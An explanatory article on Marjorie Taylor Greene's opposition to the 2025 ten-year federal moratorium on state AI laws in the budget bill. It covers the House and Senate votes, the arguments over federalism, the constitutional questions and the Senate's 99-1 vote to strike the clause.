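# Marjorie Taylor Greene's opposition to federal preemption of state AI laws

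## The ten-year ban on state AI laws and Greene's reversal

Marjorie Taylor Greene represented a Georgia district in the US House of Representatives, as a Republican, until January 2026. In the spring of 2025 she was a close ally of President Donald Trump, and on 22 May she voted for his tax and spending bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act (here "the budget bill"). One clause, "the moratorium", would have stopped states from enforcing most of their laws on artificial intelligence for ten years. On 3 June Greene said she had not known the clause was in the bill. She became one of the moratorium's best-known Republican opponents, and after the Senate removed it in July, she opposed attempts to bring it back.

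The moratorium was a form of preemption, in which federal law displaces state law on the same matter. Preemption rests on the Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution, under which a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law. Courts often have to decide how far a federal law reaches, and The CyberWire's *Policy Deep Dive* describes two Supreme Court cases with opposite outcomes. In *Arizona v. United States* (2012), federal power over immigration displaced Arizona's own measures. In *Virginia Uranium v. Warren* (2019), the Atomic Energy Act did not displace Virginia's ban on uranium mining. Congress can reduce the uncertainty by writing preemption into the statute, as the moratorium's drafters did. But they did not write federal AI rules to replace the state ones, and few federal rules existed. Fortune (2025) reported one exception six days before the vote, a bill awaiting Trump's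 signature that stiffened penalties for sharing intimate images, real or AI-generated, without consent.

The budget bill moved under reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass budget bills by simple majority, without the 60 votes usually needed to end debate. Republicans held 53 of the 100 Senate seats, so they could pass it without Democratic votes. But the Byrd Rule bars provisions in reconciliation bills that do not change federal spending or revenue, and a ban on state regulation does not obviously change either. That is probably why the drafters put the ban in a section giving the Commerce Department money for computers.

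### What the moratorium barred

Section 43201 takes up about four pages of the bill that the U.S. House of Representatives passed, which is more than a thousand pages long. It begins by appropriating $500 million to the Commerce Department, available until 30 September 2034, to modernise federal computer systems with commercial AI. The department could spend the money on replacing its old business systems, bringing AI models into its own work and the cybersecurity of federal systems. None of the money was for the states, so no state could have kept its AI laws by turning it down.

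The ban would have stopped states, and the cities and counties within them, from enforcing any law or regulation "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems that had entered interstate commerce. The ten years would have run from the day the budget bill became law. Trump signed it on 4 July 2025, so the ban would have lasted until July 2035, about nine months after the Commerce Department's money expired.

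The ban's definitions were broad. An "automated decision system" was any computational process derived from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI that produces a score, classification or recommendation to replace or materially influence human decisions. Under this definition, a simple statistical formula for screening tenants would count, even if no one would call it AI.

Paragraph (2) set out what states could go on enforcing. It spared laws that smooth the way for AI, on three conditions:

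- The law's primary purpose and effect had to be to remove legal obstacles to AI, or to streamline such things as licensing, zoning and procurement so that people adopt AI more easily.
- The law could place no substantive requirement on AI (on design, data handling, documentation or civil liability, for example) unless federal law imposed the same requirement, or a generally applicable law imposed it equally on comparable systems without AI.
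- Any fee or bond had to be reasonable, based on cost, and the same for comparable systems without AI.

The drafters joined these conditions with "and", so read literally, the text required a law to meet all of them. On that reading, an ordinary consumer-protection law that treats AI like any other product would fail the first condition, because its purpose is not to promote AI. To use such a law against an AI company, a state would have had to argue that the law did not "regulate" AI at all. Paragraph (2) also clearly exempted any provision whose violation carries a criminal penalty.

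Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, listed the laws at risk in *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws* (Cantwell, 2025). They included a Colorado law, due to take effect in February 2026, that required developers and users of high-risk AI systems to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination. She also listed a Utah law requiring certain businesses to tell consumers when they are dealing with generative AI, and a California law requiring developers to publish information about their training data. Cantwell opposed the moratorium, but that is little reason to doubt these examples, because all three laws regulate AI by name. She was more cautious about Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects a person's voice against simulation, and wrote only that the moratorium could preempt it.

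Laws that make it a crime to spread AI-generated deepfakes would have survived the moratorium, which exempted criminal penalties. But Cantwell pointed out that this exception did not cover laws that let victims of sexual deepfakes sue. Washington State had such a law, and she thought the moratorium would probably block it.

The ban applied only to enforcement, so states could still have passed new AI laws, though Cantwell doubted they would bother. The National Conference of State Legislatures had counted at least 75 new AI measures passed in 28 states before the middle of 2025, according to the fact-checking site PolitiFact (Tuquero, 2025).

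### The vote and the reversal

The House passed the budget bill on the morning of 22 May, after debating it overnight. The vote was 215 to 214, with one member voting present, according to the House Republican Cloakroom's *Wednesday May 21st 2025* (2025), a summary of floor business that lists the vote under the previous day's sitting. All 215 votes in favour came from Republicans, including Greene. Two Republicans, Thomas Massie of Kentucky and Warren Davidson of Ohio, joined 212 Democrats in voting against it. If Greene had voted no and the other votes had stayed the same, the bill would have failed 214 to 215. The same was true of every other Republican who voted yes, so each of them had leverage before the vote.

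On 3 June, after the House had passed the bill, Greene wrote on X, "Full transparency, I did not know about this section." She cited pages 278-279, which contain the ban and most of its exceptions in the House-passed text. Nitzberg (2025), in *Marjorie Taylor Greene sounds alarm over AI provision*, reported for Fox News that she called the clause a violation of states' rights and asked the Senate to strip it out. She added that she would have voted against the bill had she known about the clause.

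Greene also threatened in the post to vote against the bill if it returned to the House with the clause still in it. Any change in the Senate would require another House vote. She repeated the threat at a House Oversight Committee hearing on 5 June, and called the matter a "red line" in an interview for *Artificial Intelligence Regulation Hotly Debated on Hill* (Caldwell, 2025).

According to NewsNation's *Rep. Marjorie Taylor Greene says she'll oppose Trump's budget bill over AI*, Republican leaders could lose three of their own votes and still pass a party-line bill if every member was present. Massie and Davidson already accounted for two. If both held firm, Greene would have been the third, so she could not have blocked the bill alone at full attendance, but one more Republican defection would have sunk it. Greene's threat to vote no also set her against the White House. House Speaker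 Mike Johnson told Caldwell that Trump supported the clause "in its current form".

### Whether the text came too late

Democrats had all voted against the bill, and some responded harshly. Eric Swalwell of California told Greene, with an expletive, that her one job was to read the bill. Raw Story's *'Watch carefully': Marjorie Taylor Greene doubles down in new 'warning'* (2025) includes a reply from Sean Casten of Illinois, who compared her to a surgeon who wishes in hindsight that he had washed his hands. The conservative commentator Dana Loesch also criticized Greene, writing that she should have read the bill "instead of doing this". Gregory Minchak of the Lincoln Project, a group that campaigns against Trump, asked whether her staff had failed to brief her or she had failed to read the briefing. His criticism is perhaps fairer, since few members read a thousand pages themselves and all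 of them employ people to do it.

Greene's main answer was that the text arrived too late. Latin Times' *Marjorie Taylor Greene Admits She Didn’t Read Trump Spending Bill* (2025) quotes her as saying that members do not see the complete bill until "very close to the time to vote". She also told reporters that it was hard to read over 1,000 pages that kept changing up to the last minute.

This description of the bill is accurate. According to The New York Times' *After Muscling Their Bill Through the House, Some Republicans Have Regrets* (2025), the final version was 1,037 pages long and reached the floor at 10:40 p.m. on 21 May, leaving members about eight hours overnight to read it. Mike Flood, a Nebraska Republican, also admitted at a town hall that he had voted for the bill without knowing that it would limit judges' power to hold people in contempt of court.

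But the House Energy and Commerce Committee had published the moratorium on Sunday 11 May, eleven days before the vote, as IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported at the time. The committee debated it from 13 May into the early hours of 14 May. A Democratic amendment to remove it failed, as Hendrix reported in *US House Committee Advances 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Regulation* (2025), and the committee approved the text by 29 votes to 24. Greene was not on the committee, so she had no vote there and no particular duty to follow the debate.

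The moratorium was already in the full bill before the last night. It appears on pages 292 to 294 of the version that the U.S. House of Representatives (2025) printed after its Budget Committee reported the bill on 20 May, under the same section number and the heading "Moratorium". The last-minute changes narrowed the ban somewhat. The earlier wording covered any law "regulating" AI, without the limit to systems in interstate commerce, and had no exception for criminal penalties. A search of that document for "artificial intelligence" would have found the broader ban two days before the final version.

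The clause had already drawn attention in Congress and the press. Jan Schakowsky, an Illinois Democrat, warned as soon as the text came out that the ban would "let deepfakes spread" and allow AI companies to ignore privacy protections. Broadband Breakfast's *House Commerce Proposes 10-Year Ban on State AI Regulations* carried her statement. *U.S. House Republicans aim to ban state-level AI laws for 10 years* (Gross, 2025), published by the news service States Newsroom on 15 May, described the proposal as the first major signal of how Congress might approach AI. Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, tried and failed to have the ban removed in the Rules Committee, the last stop before the floor. Brendan Boyle, a Pennsylvania Democrat, said he had brought it up during the debate on the bill.

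Greene's own votes that night weaken her complaint about the process. The resolution that brought the bill to the floor allowed two hours of debate and treated the amended text as already read. The Congressional Record (2025) shows that Greene voted twice to proceed with it over Democratic objections, at about 12:30 and 1:00 a.m. Between midnight and the first vote, Morgan Griffith, a Virginia Republican, told the House that he had read both the bill and the amendment that leaders had added hours before. Griffith sat on the Energy and Commerce Committee, so he already knew much of the text, but his remark suggests that reading it was possible.

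Greene's second answer fits the facts better. She told Fox News that she should have "been able to trust Republicans" and had not expected a Republican bill to take powers away from the states. The warnings inside the House came mostly from Democrats, and the committee's Republican chairman, Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, had dismissed them as a "fear campaign", so a member who trusted the party would have had little reason to look further.

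Greene would still have had to miss the objections from other Republicans. Tuquero cites a statement by Alan Wilson, the Republican attorney general of South Carolina, against a "federal proposal to strip states of authority over AI". Wilson published it on 16 May, six days before Greene voted, and made much the same complaint in it as she did in her post of 3 June.

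## Greene's arguments for state control of AI law, and the replies

Greene made her case against the moratorium twice in the two days after her post on X. On 4 June she gave a five-minute speech on the House floor, which the Congressional Record (2025) prints under the heading "Protecting Federalism". On 5 June she questioned five witnesses at a House Oversight Committee hearing on how federal agencies use AI. MeriTalk, a news site covering government technology, reported that she presided over the hearing, but Nancy Mace of South Carolina chaired most of it and Greene took over just before her own turn to speak, according to the transcript, the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's *The Federal Government in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

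### Limits on federal power

Greene's main argument was that federalism, the division of power between the national government and the states, should apply to every industry. She uses the term interchangeably with "states' rights". "Federal power must always be limited and State power protected," she told the House. She also urged members to be careful about what they passed "no matter what political party holds office", presumably because a later Democratic majority could use the same power against Republican states.

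At the hearing she asked each witness whether they supported federalism, yes or no. Four said yes, some with qualifications, and the fifth said he could not answer. Bruce Schneier, a security technologist at Harvard whom the Democrats had invited, added that the moratorium was "nutty". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called federalism a "two-sided coin" of states' rights and interstate commerce. Greene replied, "It is one side, state rights or none." Thierer's description is closer to the Constitution, which gives Congress power over commerce among the states.

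Clay Higgins, a Louisiana Republican, had defended the clause earlier in the hearing. He said that AI is inherently interstate commerce, and that states could still debate and pass AI laws because the federal government was only "asking for a pause on enforcement". His first point has some merit, since developers usually sell the same model in every state. His second is weak because the clause was binding, and state laws protect nobody while states are banned from enforcing them.

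House Speaker Mike Johnson argued that "we're not taking away states' rights", since states would keep their criminal laws and their "laws of general applicability". Thierer also told the hearing that the moratorium spared such laws. They were right about criminal laws, but the wording of the exceptions left it unclear whether general laws were spared. But Greene was defending the states' power to write rules specifically for AI, and the moratorium would have stopped them from enforcing most of those rules.

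Melanie Stansbury, a New Mexico Democrat, had been on the House floor during Greene's speech. She told the hearing that she agreed with "literally everything" Greene had said, and remarked that bipartisan agreement was rare. She also feared the Trump administration would combine federal and state records on Americans, and that states would be unable to protect their residents' data.

Some Republicans on the committee were sympathetic too. John McGuire of Virginia agreed with Greene that "somehow we missed" the moratorium. Andy Biggs of Arizona submitted an article as evidence that states can regulate AI responsibly, along with a new Arizona law against AI-generated sexual images of children. That law carries criminal penalties, so the moratorium would not have applied to it.

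Greene also told the hearing that, as far as she knew, nobody in either party had raised the clause while the bill was going through the House. At the end of the hearing, Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat on the Energy and Commerce Committee, corrected her, recalling that Democrats had objected to it in that committee.

### An unpredictable technology

Greene's second argument was that nobody knows what AI will become, so Congress should not restrict the states for ten years. She asked the five witnesses whether they could predict AI one, five or ten years ahead. None said they could, and Schneier answered "Not a chance." More than 260 state legislators had made a related argument in a letter to Congress on 3 June, the day of Greene's post. They wrote that states needed to experiment with different approaches while the technology was new.

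But uncertainty can also be a reason to wait before regulating. Thierer had earlier proposed a "learning period", a pause in which the industry could develop and the federal government could learn. Ellen Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers, calls that proposal fairly modest in *House Moratorium on State AI Laws is Over-Broad, Unproductive, and Likely Unconstitutional* (2025). It would have blocked new general-purpose AI regulators but let states require developers to be transparent. The House version would have barred states from imposing documentation requirements, and it would have lasted ten years, which Goodman calls "virtually forever in AI time". She thinks three years would be a plausible learning period.

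When Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, asked about merging AI with the human body, Thierer also said that existing laws on civil rights, consumer protection and fraud already apply to AI. That answers Greene where AI causes a familiar harm by new means, such as a chatbot that deceives customers, but not where no existing law covers the harm, which was her main concern. Congress could have repealed the moratorium if such a harm appeared, but a single state legislature could act sooner, since repeal would have required both chambers and probably the president to agree.

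### China and the patchwork of state laws

Supporters of the moratorium told Greene that American companies needed it to compete with China. She shared that goal but opposed the moratorium as a way to achieve it. In her speech, she said that states had always competed for industries by making it easy to do business and could do the same for AI. In an interview for *Speaker Johnson, Marjorie Taylor Greene at Loggerheads on Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Caldwell, 2025), she said that governors who wanted AI jobs would pass "very few laws or regulations" and that other states would regulate, "but that's the states' rights".

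Johnson told Caldwell that "deep blue states" might stifle AI with regulation and weaken the country's position against China and other enemies. Some of the supporting analysis was classified, he said, so the public cannot judge how strong it was.

Greene's argument about competition does not fully answer Johnson's concern. A company can choose where to locate, but it cannot easily avoid the laws of the states where it sells. An AI developer that moved to Georgia would still have to follow Colorado's rules on high-risk AI if it did business in Colorado. A large state with strict rules can therefore affect products everywhere, including in Georgia.

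Thierer focused more on cost. In his written testimony for the hearing, *Adam Thierer Congressional Testimony* (2025), he warned that legislators had introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in the first five months of 2025, most of them in the states. He argued that complying with a patchwork of laws would be expensive, especially for small developers. Bhavin Shah, who runs the software company Moveworks, made a similar point when Greene asked him about federalism. He supported states' rights but said that a young company needs help dealing with 50 states.

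Thierer also cited an estimate by the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group, that preemption would improve the federal budget by up to $269 billion over ten years. The gain would come from cheaper government purchasing and from higher tax receipts as AI made workers more productive. Both figures deserve some caution. Most bills never become law, and states had adopted only some 75 new AI measures by mid-2025. The $269 billion estimate comes from a group whose members would benefit from preemption, and it depends on how much state laws would slow the use of AI.

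Supporters of a moratorium cite as precedent the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which barred states and localities from imposing certain internet taxes for three years. Thierer told Stansbury that he had worked with Congress on that law, though he had not written the AI clause. Goodman considers it a poor comparison. The tax law restricted one well-defined kind of law, while the AI moratorium covered almost any rule on a vast range of software. Congress also kept extending the tax ban and made it permanent in 2016, so opponents could reasonably doubt that an AI moratorium would end on time.

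Greene's best reply concerned what would replace the state laws. When Johnson said a federal response was appropriate, she answered that she had not "read that bill yet". She refused to give up the states' powers in return for a promise. Her reply is a serious problem for the patchwork argument, which supports replacing 50 state rules with one national rule, not with none. House members did not produce the kind of proposal she was asking for until June 2026, five months after she had left Congress. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) describes it as a bipartisan framework for AI governance.

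### Jobs in Georgia

Greene's fourth argument was about jobs in her district, which depends on manufacturing. If Georgia could not make laws to protect them, she told the hearing, "people are going to go hungry". In a post quoted in Fox 10 Phoenix's *MTG says again she will oppose Trump's Big Beautiful Bill* (2025), she put the district's unemployment rate at 2.8% and warned that AI could make it one of the highest in the country.

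The witnesses disagreed about how many jobs AI would destroy. Thierer pointed out that ten years earlier people had expected AI to replace radiologists, and that there were now more radiologists than ever. Shah said that most of his customers had increased their staff. But Linda Miller, who founded a company that uses AI to detect fraud, expected it to displace many people, and said the country lacked the training to move them into new jobs. Schneier also expected losses, particularly among junior lawyers and others who learn their profession on the job.

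Even if Greene was right about the threat to jobs, she did not name a law that Georgia should pass. The moratorium would probably have blocked a law limiting when a factory may replace workers with AI. It would not have stopped Georgia from paying for retraining or raising unemployment benefits, because neither regulates AI. Her third and fourth arguments are also in tension, because a state that attracts AI companies with light rules will find it harder to limit their products' effect on local jobs. Greene could answer that each state should make that choice for itself, but that reply relies on her argument about federal power.

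### Whether Congress had the power

Greene's case was mostly political. She argued that Congress should not take the power to regulate AI from the states. Legal scholars disagree on the separate question of whether the Constitution would have allowed Congress to do so.

The Supremacy Clause covers only valid federal laws, so the moratorium needed a basis in one of Congress's powers. The obvious one is the Commerce Clause power to regulate commerce among the states, which the Supreme Court reads broadly. On this point, *HAL 9000 Among the Several States* cites *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), in which the Court held that Congress could ban marijuana that patients grew for their own use, even though California allowed it. The Institute for Law & AI, a research group, has no doubt that Congress can preempt some state AI laws by statute, though a president generally cannot do so alone.

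Goodman is less sure that the commerce power covers the whole moratorium. Tennessee might want to regulate educational software that a Tennessee company makes for Tennessee schools, and it is hard to see what is interstate about that. But the House text covered only systems that had "entered into interstate commerce", so it may not have applied to such software. Even if it did, after *Raich*, Congress can often regulate local activity that, taken together, affects a national market.

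The more difficult objection comes from the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states or the people the powers the Constitution does not give the federal government. From it the Supreme Court has derived an anti-commandeering rule, under which Congress may regulate people and companies but may not give orders to state governments. Congress cannot require states to regulate radioactive waste to federal standards (*New York v. United States*, 1992) or make state officers enforce a federal gun law (*Printz v. United States*, 1997).

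In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Court applied the same rule to prohibitions. It struck down a federal provision that forbade states to authorise sports betting but did not make the betting itself a federal crime. *Algorithmic Supremacy*, by the law firm Epstein Becker Green, notes that Justice Samuel Alito treated an order not to act as no less an intrusion on the states than an order to act. The moratorium began "no State or political subdivision thereof may enforce", which looks very much like such an order.

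Jared Riggs, then a student at Yale Law School, argues in *Moratoria After Murphy* that the moratorium would have survived anyway. He points out that the Airline Deregulation Act also describes laws that states "may not enact or enforce". The Court in *Murphy* accepted that act because, whatever its wording, it gives airlines a federal right to operate free of certain state laws. A moratorium could likewise give AI companies and users a right to be free of state AI laws.

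The remaining objection is that Congress must replace the state laws it displaces with some federal rules. Riggs concedes that Congress has usually done so, but finds no case in which the Supreme Court struck down an explicit preemption clause because too little federal regulation accompanied it. The Court has also struck down state laws that burden interstate commerce when Congress had passed nothing on the subject, such as an Illinois rule on truck mudflaps in *Bibb v. Navajo Freight Lines* (1959). Riggs reasons that if the Commerce Clause can create a gap in the law by itself, Congress can create one by statute. Riggs still thinks that broad preemption without a federal standard would be bad policy.

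Riggs probably has the stronger argument about laws that regulate private companies, but Goodman has the stronger one about laws that govern the state itself. Texas, for example, was considering a bill that would make state agencies disclose when they use AI to deal with the public. A federal ban on enforcing such a law would stop Texas from instructing its own agencies without freeing any private person from regulation, and *Murphy* gives little support for that. A court might therefore have upheld most of the moratorium and struck down its application to the states' own use of AI. No court had to decide, because the Senate removed the clause.

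If the courts would have upheld most of the clause, the states' main protection was in Congress. Hung (2026), in a study of the clause, discusses this idea as the "political safeguards of federalism". On this view, states rely less on judges than on elected representatives willing to defend state powers, as Greene did here.

### Greene's own national ban

Six months after her speech, Greene asked Congress to override state policy on another subject, gender-transition treatment for minors. The House passed her Protect Children's Innocence Act by 216 to 211 on 17 December 2025. The bill would make it a federal crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to perform gender-transition surgery on a minor or to supply puberty blockers or hormones for that purpose. More than half the states already banned such treatment, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation, so the bill would mainly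 change the law in states that allowed it.

The bill relies on a very broad reading of the commerce power, broader than Higgins's claim that AI is interstate commerce by nature. Its text in the Congressional Record lists seven circumstances, any one of which would bring a case under federal law. For example, the law would apply if the doctor used an instrument that had once crossed a state line, or if the treatment "affected" interstate commerce in some other way. Almost any operation or prescription would qualify.

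Another Republican, Chip Roy of Texas, raised this problem when he warned against "expansive uses of the Commerce Clause" and drafted an amendment to narrow the bill. It would have limited federal jurisdiction to four situations, which the House Democratic Whip's *H.R. 3492* (2025) lists as federal property, federal actors, federally funded entities, and taking a minor across state lines for treatment. Roy did not offer the amendment for a vote.

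Greene attacked the amendment because it would have left some state policies in place. *Greene’s Anti-Trans Bill Passes the House* (Nicole) quotes her complaint that it would protect California's "policies and laws". In posts described in Out's *Marjorie Taylor Greene’s bill criminalizing gender-affirming care for minors passes*, she said that her own version used the Commerce Clause to criminalise this care nationwide. She also told The Washington Times (2025) that the bill reflected an executive order by Trump and the campaign promises of every Republican. These statements explain why she wanted a national ban, but they do not reconcile it with her view that federal power must always be limited.

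Her position is partly defensible. The bill would regulate doctors directly, not give orders to state governments, and it would replace the state policies it overrode with a federal rule. In her answer to Johnson, she had objected that the moratorium offered no such rule, so she could consistently oppose preemption that leaves a gap in the law while supporting a national criminal ban. But in June she had gone further and defended the right of states to regulate AI even where she expected their rules to be stricter than Georgia's, and in December she did not extend the same tolerance to California.

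## The Senate's 99-1 vote and Trump's July 2025 AI orders

In early June, Greene told Caldwell, who covers Congress for the conservative Daily Signal, that she had heard the Senate might remove the moratorium under the Byrd Rule. Ted Cruz of Texas, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee and championed the moratorium, was also aware of this risk. On 5 June his committee published a new version. A committee aide said the Byrd Rule had prompted the change, according to Roll Call's *Revamped Senate AI provision faces quick opposition* (2025).

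### A ban tied to broadband money

Under the funding condition in Cruz's version, a state would lose federal money if it regulated AI in ways the federal government opposed. The money came from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment programme (BEAD), which Congress created in 2021 with more than $42 billion to extend high-speed internet. Cruz's version would add $500 million and let states also spend BEAD money on AI infrastructure.

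Congress often uses funding conditions to get states to do what it cannot order them to do. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court let it withhold 5% of a state's federal highway money if the state allowed people under 21 to buy alcohol. But in *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), the Court held that Congress could not threaten to withhold all of a state's existing Medicaid money to make it expand that health programme, because the state would have no real choice. It therefore mattered how much federal money a state would lose by enforcing its AI laws.

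Cruz said the condition applied to at most $500 million, shared among the states that wanted it. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Chairman Cruz Releases Updated Budget Reconciliation Text* calls the programme "optional". But Cantwell argued in *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding* that the condition applied to the whole $42.45 billion. The government had already committed that money to the states, but they had not yet committed it to the companies that would build the networks. Utah, for example, had $317 million at stake. Cantwell wrote that even if Utah wanted none of the new money, it would have to stop enforcing its AI disclosure law or risk its existing grant.

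TCAI's *New version of 10-year state AI law ban tied to broadband funding* (2025) reproduces the 5 June version, and its wording supports Cantwell. It barred the government from committing any money under "this section", meaning the whole BEAD statute, to a state that broke the moratorium. It also allowed the Commerce Department to take back grants from such a state. Axios (2025) reported that Doug Calidas of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, read Cruz's later text the same way. Since the department could choose whether to take a grant back, a state would have had to guess what Trump's officials would do. A state with many homes still waiting for broadband would have found that risk hard to take.

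The 5 June version also left out the House's exemption for laws with criminal penalties, so a state might have risked its broadband money by prosecuting someone under an AI deepfake law. Cruz's later revision clarified that participating states could keep technology-neutral laws, such as consumer protection and intellectual property laws.

### The parliamentarian's ruling

The Congressional Research Service's *The Senate's Byrd Rule* (2025) lists six tests for whether a provision is "extraneous" to a budget bill. The two most relevant here exclude provisions that do not change spending or revenue and provisions whose budgetary effect is "merely incidental" to some other purpose. The first test makes an exception for the terms and conditions on which the government spends money, which usually include rules about who is eligible for a grant. A rule that limited grants to states that suspended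 their AI laws therefore had a much better chance under the Byrd Rule than the House's bare ban.

The rule applies only if a senator objects to a provision. If the presiding officer agrees with the objection, the Senate strikes the provision from the bill unless 60 senators vote to waive the rule. The presiding officer takes advice from the Senate parliamentarian, who also reviews the text with Senate staff beforehand, a process called the "Byrd bath". Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, promised on 3 June to object to the House's wording.

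The parliamentarian, Elizabeth MacDonough, accepted Cruz's clause over the weekend of 21-22 June. By then he had set aside $25 million for contracts on AI infrastructure and renamed the moratorium a "temporary pause", though it still lasted ten years. Sources told Axios that the money had helped the clause survive. But on 26 June MacDonough asked Cruz to rewrite the clause, according to a Bloomberg report cited in PYMNTS's *Senate Parliamentarian Raises Doubts About Provision Banning State AI Rules*. *Senate Says AI Is In, Some Spectrum Parts Out Of Budget Bill* (Bublé, 2025) reported that she had cleared the updated version by the following day.

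After the first ruling, Greene could no longer count on procedure to block the clause. On Monday 23 June she called it a "POISON PILL" and a "dirty trick", and wrote that those who "snuck it in will be responsible for failure". *‘Big, Beautiful Bill’ Could Be Killed by This Under-the-Radar Disagreement* (Caldwell, 2025) also quotes her complaint that the bill was supposed to carry out Trump's promises on taxes, energy, the border and immigration, "NOT AI". She presented her opposition as loyalty to Trump's programme, even though Speaker Johnson had said Trump supported the clause.

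### Blackburn, Cruz and the vote

Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee was the most important Republican senator in the dispute. Her state had the ELVIS Act and a large music industry to protect. At a hearing in May, she had opposed a moratorium, saying that Congress could not call for one until it had passed federal protections that would preempt state law. Her objection was narrower than Greene's because she would accept preemption once Congress had written rules she liked, while Greene had refused any trade-off with states' rights.

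At the end of June, Blackburn and Cruz agreed on a compromise that would have cut the moratorium to five years and exempted some state laws, including those protecting children online and certain copyright rules, according to The Decoder's *US Senate moves to block state AI laws for five years*. Blackburn abandoned it on the evening of 30 June. She thanked Cruz for his efforts in a statement to MeriTalk, but said the wording could still let technology companies "exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". She wanted Congress to pass the Kids Online Safety Act and a privacy law first.

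Blackburn then joined Cantwell in sponsoring an amendment to remove the clause. Its only instruction was "Strike section 40012." The Senate adopted it by 99 votes to 1 early on 1 July during a "vote-a-rama", a marathon session in which senators offer one amendment after another. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote to keep the clause.

Opposition to the clause was less complete than the 99-1 vote suggests. Cruz himself voted to strike it. So did Bernie Moreno of Ohio, who had argued a week earlier that "AI doesn't understand state borders" and that companies could not work with a patchwork of 50 states. After Blackburn left the deal, the clause's supporters had little to gain by voting to keep it and losing.

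Cruz's solution to the Byrd Rule had also lost him support. Axios reported that some Republicans objected to the clause because they valued their states' AI laws and because, unlike the House version, it also put their states' internet grants at risk.

Greene called the result a "huge win for federalism". In a post quoted in Newsmax's *Rep. Greene* (2025), she wrote that she had told the White House she could not support the bill with the moratorium in it, and she thanked Blackburn for getting the moratorium removed. She did not say in the post how the White House responded. In June, she had told Caldwell that White House staff wrote the bill "hand in hand" with House committees, and that she questioned where the clause had come from.

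The Senate passed the rest of the bill later on 1 July, and the House approved the Senate's version on 3 July by 218 votes to 214. The Clerk of the House recorded no absences and no votes of "present". Jansen reported for USA Today that only two of the 220 Republicans voted no, Thomas Massie and Brian Fitzpatrick of Pennsylvania. Greene therefore voted yes, which was consistent with her threat because it applied only if the clause was still in the bill.

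### Greene's influence on the result

The best evidence for Greene's influence is the House margin. Republican leaders had won by one vote in May, and Caldwell judged in June that they could hardly risk losing hers. In July, the bill would still have passed by 217 to 215 if she had voted no, but one more Republican defection would have tied the vote at 216 and defeated the bill.

Andy Biggs, who had defended state AI laws at the hearing on 5 June, and John McGuire were possible allies for that second vote. On 9 June the House Freedom Caucus, a group of hard-line conservatives, sent Republican senators a memo opposing the preemption clause. The caucus wrote that Congress "does not fully understand the implications" of AI regulation, which is close to Greene's argument that the technology is unpredictable. The Office of Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester's *Blunt Rochester, Cantwell, Commerce Committee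 Democrats Call for Regular Order* (2025) quotes the memo. The caucus had expelled Greene in 2023, so it was unlikely to be acting at her direction. Nearly all its members had voted for the bill in May, and opposing one clause did not commit them to voting against the whole bill.

Caldwell also reported on 6 June that senators had increasingly scrutinised the clause since Greene spoke out. The timing is consistent with her having caused the scrutiny but does not show that she did. Cruz published his rewrite two days after her first post, but his committee attributed it to the Byrd Rule, which would have been a problem even if she had not objected.

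Much of the opposition also predated Greene's. House Democrats had tried to remove the clause in committee in May. Alan Wilson, South Carolina's attorney general, objected on 16 May, and 40 state attorneys general eventually opposed the clause, according to *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, a statement from the Senate Commerce Committee's Democratic side. Blackburn's remarks at the May hearing came before Greene's post. The letter from more than 260 state legislators came out on the same day as the post, but its signatories came from all 50 states, StateScoop reported, so the organisers must have started earlier.

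Others later joined Greene in opposing the clause, for their own reasons. By 6 June, Josh Hawley of Missouri, a frequent critic of large technology companies, was planning an amendment with Democrats to remove it. On 27 June, 17 Republican governors, including Brian Kemp of Georgia, asked congressional leaders to remove it. They complained that Congress would block state protections while waiting for "as-yet-unwritten regulations", an argument Greene had also made in reply to Johnson. But the governors also had state laws to defend, and they cited examples from Arkansas and Utah in their letter.

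Populists outside Congress had another motive for opposing the moratorium. Mike Davis, who runs the conservative advocacy group the Article III Project, told Steve Bannon's programme that the moratorium would let technology companies "censor conservatives", Axios reported. Davis wanted to protect laws on online speech in states such as Florida and Texas. Greene's main concern was the states' right to make their own AI laws, whatever those laws contained.

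The clause seems to have been in trouble in the Senate regardless of what Greene did. All 47 members of the Democratic caucus opposed it, so they needed four Republicans to strike it. Blackburn and Hawley were two. Susan Collins of Maine co-sponsored the amendment, as the law firm blog Inside Privacy noted, and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin had expressed concerns, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Parliamentarian Rules in Favor of AI Moratorium* (2025). Johnson might have accepted a compromise, so the fourth vote was not certain, but the opponents were at least close to a majority.

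Blackburn's changes of position also fit the timing better than Greene's threat does. While Blackburn supported the compromise, a shorter moratorium had a good chance of passing. The deal collapsed within hours of her withdrawing support. Greene had been threatening to vote no for almost four weeks by then, so her threat alone cannot explain why the deal failed that night.

People involved in the fight mostly credited people other than Greene. Arkansas Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders, who led the governors' letter, praised Blackburn for "leading the charge", PBS reported. Ben Winters of the Consumer Federation of America told The Markup that pressure from advocacy groups had been key. Those groups included the Teamsters union, the NAACP and the National Association of Evangelicals. Cruz blamed China, California's governor and left-wing groups, among others. Newser's *Big Bill's AI Regulatory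 Ban Was Shot Down 99-1* points out that he did not mention the Republican governors and attorneys general either, so his omission of Greene means little.

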